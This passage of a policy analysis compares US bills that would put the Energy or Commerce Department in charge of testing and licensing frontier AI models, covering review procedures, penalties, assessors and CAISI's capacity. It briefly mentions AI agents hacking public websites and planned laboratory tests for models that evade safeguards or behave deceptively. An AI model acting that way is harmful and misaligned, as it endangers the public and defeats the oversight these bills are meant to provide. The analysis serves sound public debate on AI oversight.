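In *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, the libertarian magazine Reason objects to the bill, claiming that Energy could nationalise a developer's technology if the department judged certain dangers likely enough. It argues that fewer people would work on advanced AI if the government could take any company whose product was "too good".

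The bill tells Energy to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if such a system seems likely to arise. Congress would need to pass another law before the department could take over a company on that basis. Reason's concern about investment still has some force, because investors may worry about an option named in a statute even if no official can yet use it. That concern would be the same if Commerce ran the programme.

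Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supported the bill when it came out. Its president, Brad Carson, called it a serious attempt to create transparency and accountability for the most advanced developers. Hawley and Blumenthal also emphasised transparency, arguing that the technology's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). These arguments support mandatory testing, but they apply to Commerce about as well as to Energy. The need for classified tests is the better argument for Energy.

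### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Hawley introduced it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, says her support might be enough to get the bill a hearing, but that opposition from the AI industry could stop it.

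In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. They cited recent cases of AI agents hacking public websites and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Two weeks later, wider Senate talks on AI safety had also stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

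### A bill for nuclear risks alone

A newer House bill would keep Energy's role closer to nuclear work, its strongest field. The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct the NNSA to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems for nuclear risks. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced it in July.

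The laboratories would check whether a model revealed sensitive nuclear information, evaded its safeguards or behaved deceptively, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Representative Jacobs's office. The bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes the generation of restricted data, help in unlawfully acquiring a nuclear weapon and loss of control over nuclear facilities. The NNSA's staff are well placed to recognise such cases. The programme would not test for the framework's biological or chemical risks and would consider cyberattacks only where they threatened nuclear systems.

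Maloy wants the laboratories to test models before companies release them to the public. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reported that the bill would apply to developers that had spent $2 billion on AI over the previous five years or used very large amounts of computing power. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, described the programme as an outside look at what the models could do. He said it was "not putting guardrails on it" and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later.

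## The Department of Commerce, the senators' choice in December 2024

In the framework text published by Senator Reed's office, the senators make their case for Commerce in one sentence, suggesting that the department could use the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to carry out the overseer's duties. They don't explain how the two agencies would divide the work, but the agencies' existing roles suggest a possible division.

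The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would handle the technical work. In 2024 it was already writing guidelines for red-team tests under Biden's executive order, and it housed the AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would handle licences and enforcement. It decides which technologies companies need a licence to export, and its control list already covers the advanced chips that developers use to train large models. An overseer could use the same list to define which sellers of hardware had to vet their customers.

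### Two early objections

Nicholas Reese, the New York University professor who opposed a new agency, also had doubts about this option. He told PYMNTS that Commerce and NIST "are not set up as 'oversight' agencies as the plan envisions" and that Congress would have to pass a law to change their authority.

BIS already regulates exports, but Reese was right that its powers didn't cover the release of an AI model inside the United States. That gap mattered in June 2026, when Commerce used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI describes these powers as ad hoc and possibly open to legal challenge. Nobody had designed them for frontier AI, and they gave the company no due process.

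In a memo of 30 April 2024, the Center for AI Policy called the plan to expand NIST's responsibilities counterproductive, because NIST is committed to voluntary standards and does not want to be a regulator. Developers also let NIST's staff test their models by agreement, and they might share less with an agency that could refuse them a licence. The objection has little force against BIS, which companies already deal with as an enforcer.

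### A third body inside Commerce

The senators' bill of 19 December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have given the main job to a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in Commerce rather than to either bureau. Commerce would have had 180 days to set up the office under a new Under Secretary, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. The bill would have required the Under Secretary to have experience in national security, but not required experience in AI.

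This answers both objections. The Under Secretary could issue regulations, fine companies and prohibit a model's release, so the office would have the statutory authority that Reese found missing. NIST would keep its advisory role and help write the standards for red-team tests, and its AI Safety Institute could offer developers technical help. BIS would help set the reporting procedures and decide what chip sellers and cloud companies should ask their foreign customers.

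The office would work with eight agencies: the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services; BIS and NIST; the NNSA; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the National Security Agency. Each would have to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year, whereas the framework had only suggested such loans. The minimum of eight people would give the office a contact in each agency but would hardly be enough for a testing team.

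The Under Secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment, pay and dismissal. This would help the office compete with AI companies for engineers, a problem the framework had left open. The staff would have to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The Under Secretary could add other fields, such as chemistry, which is not on the list even though the office would review chemical risks.

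The bill authorises $50 million without specifying whether that is per year, and Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately. By comparison, CAISI was operating on about $10 million a year in mid-2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*.

The bill narrowed some of the framework's other duties. Owners of the largest data centres would report only each centre's location and owner, whereas the framework would have had hardware suppliers report large purchases or heavy use. Customer checks would apply only to foreign persons. Developers would no longer have to announce a training run in advance, but would have to report on the safeguards they used during training. The framework had not settled who would write the cybersecurity standards, and the bill gave that task to CISA.

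### Why Commerce, and why "similar to CFIUS"?

The press release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office gives no reason for choosing Commerce over the other three options. Senator Moran mentions feedback from the technology industry, government and others, but doesn't describe what they said about the choice of agency. One likely reason is convenience, since in December 2024 Commerce already had the job of collecting reports on large training runs, hosted the AI Safety Institute and controlled chip exports.

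The sponsors describe the new reviews as "similar to CFIUS". The bill therefore combines two of the framework's options by having an existing department run an interagency review. As in a CFIUS case, a company would give notice, several agencies could contribute expertise, and officials would have a fixed time to decide.

The Under Secretary could block a model without going to the president. The Under Secretary would consult other agencies on a review only as he or she "determines appropriate", and those agencies would have no vote or veto. The office would have its own staff, so it would depend less on other departments' hiring than the Treasury does when it chairs CFIUS. The drawback is that a single official would make the decision, in a department whose wider mission is to promote American business. That official could overrule the Energy Department's weapons experts even if they warned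 that a model was dangerous.

### One model's path through the review

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell access to it. The bill would cover the model because its training exceeded 10^26 operations, the same threshold the framework uses. "Deploying" the model would include giving anyone outside the company access, so delivering it only to the Pentagon would count, but using it internally would not.

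The company would first run what the sponsors call a "take-home test", which the Under Secretary would have designed with the other agencies. The test would measure whether the model's outputs raised chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above a baseline. The bill defines that baseline as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model, so a tester might compare how far people get on a dangerous task with the new model and without it.

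People in the comparison group could presumably use search engines and any AI model trained below the threshold. As those smaller models improved, this baseline would rise, and a new frontier model would seem to add less danger than an earlier one with the same abilities.

The company would then send the results to the Under Secretary with a written notice. The Under Secretary could open a review, which would have to finish within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. Reviewers would score the results against a standard rubric, decide whether the company's safeguards were sufficient and check that it had followed the other rules. They could also demand any other material they considered necessary, which might include access to the model, but no provision requires the office to run its own tests.

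The company would get the result within five days of the review's end. If the Under Secretary prohibited the release, the company would receive an explanation and could ask for another review, again limited to 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A company that lost two reviews and then appealed could wait up to 280 days for the government's decisions, plus the time it took to improve the model and prepare its filings.

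### Release unless the government objects

Under the framework's licensing rule, a model would stay unreleased if the overseer did nothing. The bill instead bars release only after the Under Secretary has prohibited it, so a developer that had met the other requirements could release its model if the office did nothing.

The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" in their press release. The phrase doesn't appear in the bill, but several provisions together have that effect. The review is optional. To stop a release, the Under Secretary must find that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security and notify the company within five days of finishing the review. An Under Secretary who missed that deadline would lose the power to prohibit the model on the basis of that review.

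It is less clear whether a company could release its model during a review. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window, but the bill applies the 90-day limit to the reviewers and does not expressly require the company to wait. Commerce could have required this by regulation, since the bill lets the Secretary set timelines for developers' duties. Without such a rule, a company could publish a model's weights the day after giving notice, and a later prohibition could not recall copies already made.

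The bill also drops the tiered licences, which would have allowed a risky model to be approved for vetted customers only. The two options it gives the Under Secretary are to prohibit a release or let it proceed, although a company could presumably propose a more limited release in a second review. The bill also doesn't expressly empower the office to withdraw a model that passed review and later proved dangerous.

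The bill includes penalties, which the framework did not. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and any violation of the bill's rules could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. A company that skipped the test would risk only the fine, because the prison term applies to models that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. The maximum fine would total $365 million over a year, which some frontier developers could afford.

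### Praise, and a problem with the take-home test

The Center for AI Policy, which had criticised the framework in April for relying on NIST, welcomed the bill. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) that the bill would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". Green-Lowe liked that it combined business-friendly features, such as the 90-day limit, with the threat of prison and daily fines.

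The statement gets some details wrong. It puts an "Assistant Secretary" in charge of the office, but the bill creates an Under Secretary, a higher rank. It also describes "a team of 50 technical experts", but the office could hire up to 50 people outside civil service rules, and they would not all have to be technical experts. The office could also have ordinary civil servants and the employees on loan from other agencies.

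The bill included little of what MIRI had requested in its comments on the framework seven months earlier. MIRI had argued for external audits on the grounds that AI labs "should not be responsible for grading their own homework". Under the bill, the government would evaluate the test results, but the company would still run the tests. A company that made only a modest effort to draw out dangerous answers would get reassuring results, and reviewers who saw only those results might not notice that the testing was weak.

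The bill also rules out the autonomy tests that MIRI wanted, because it forbids the Under Secretary from requiring tests for anything beyond the listed weapons and cyber risks. The regulator could not change the computing threshold either. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would send Congress any recommended changes to the definition of a frontier model, which would take effect only if Congress passed them.

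The Center for AI Policy acknowledged that the bill came too late to pass in that Congress. Romney hoped it would be "a starting point for discussion" for the next Congress and the incoming administration.

### Commerce in the 2026 bills

Lawmakers again proposed putting Commerce in charge in 2026, but they disagreed about which part of the department should lead. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. CAISI would be the act's lead administrator, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office. The draft would move CAISI out of NIST and give it $100 million a year, Bullock reports. Congress would thus deal with NIST's reluctance to regulate in another way, by separating the testers from NIST and making them regulators.

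The two representatives changed course in July with the FRONTIER Act. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private organisations to assess developers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The official's title resembles the one in the senators' bill, but the Secretary of Commerce would make the appointment without a Senate vote. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries and that the bill never mentions CAISI.

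Under that version, each of the largest developers would choose and hire a licensed private assessor. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, says the assessor would see the company's records and report every six months on whether its safety practices were adequate. Commerce would intervene directly only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then suspend its development or use. Commerce would need fewer engineers of its own, and King expects competition to attract experts who have worked at AI companies.

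Competition among auditors could also lower standards. Bullock warns, of a similar scheme in Illinois, that auditors chosen and paid by AI companies will compete to cause them the least trouble. Bullock proposes strict federal rules on auditors' licences and conflicts of interest, and considers experienced federal departments such as Commerce far better at making them than any state agency. But Bullock is comparing federal departments with state agencies, so this doesn't show that Commerce would do better than Energy.

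By early December 2026, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other proposals had appeared. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, an idea the four senators had dropped. Both it and the FRONTIER Act rely on private organisations to assess developers.

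Under the third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew. The bill would therefore cover the risks during development that MIRI had wanted the senators to address.

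The bill's sponsors are Jacobs and Maloy, who also introduced the ATOMIC Act, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argues that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals but object to its timetable, under which the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

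### Could CAISI do the work?

Any plan that has CAISI test models before release depends on how many it can test well, so the centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about another proposal, whose release requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The institute also notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

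CAISI's staff of about 30 is small for that job. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that a stronger version would need 80 to 150 technical staff, $67 million to $155 million a year, and another $155 million to $275 million to set up. Even the lowest annual figure is more than the $50 million in the senators' bill. But the federation's centre would run its own tests, conduct research and advise the president in emergencies, while the senators' office would mostly review companies' results.

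Much of the set-up cost is for security. The federation thinks a few hundred advanced processors could be enough to evaluate frontier models, but they would need a facility that could withstand attacks by foreign governments. Some tests require holding a model's weights, which CAISI could not do safely without such a facility. The federation suggests that CAISI use classified computers at the Energy Department's laboratories in the meantime. Commerce would then be in charge of the tests but would depend on Energy for some of the most sensitive ones.

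Daniel King would keep CAISI out of regulation even if Congress gave it more money. CAISI could develop trusted testing methods while other officials handled licensing and enforcement, much as the senators had planned for NIST and their review office. That would preserve CAISI's cooperative relationship with developers, but those officials would still need enough expertise to understand its findings.

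Even with funding, Commerce might not use its powers. Bullock doubts that the department would treat AI oversight as a priority under Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Under the senators' bill, Lutnick would have heard developers' appeals. Bullock still thinks Congress should grant the legal powers early, so that they are available if further evidence of danger changes the administration's mind.
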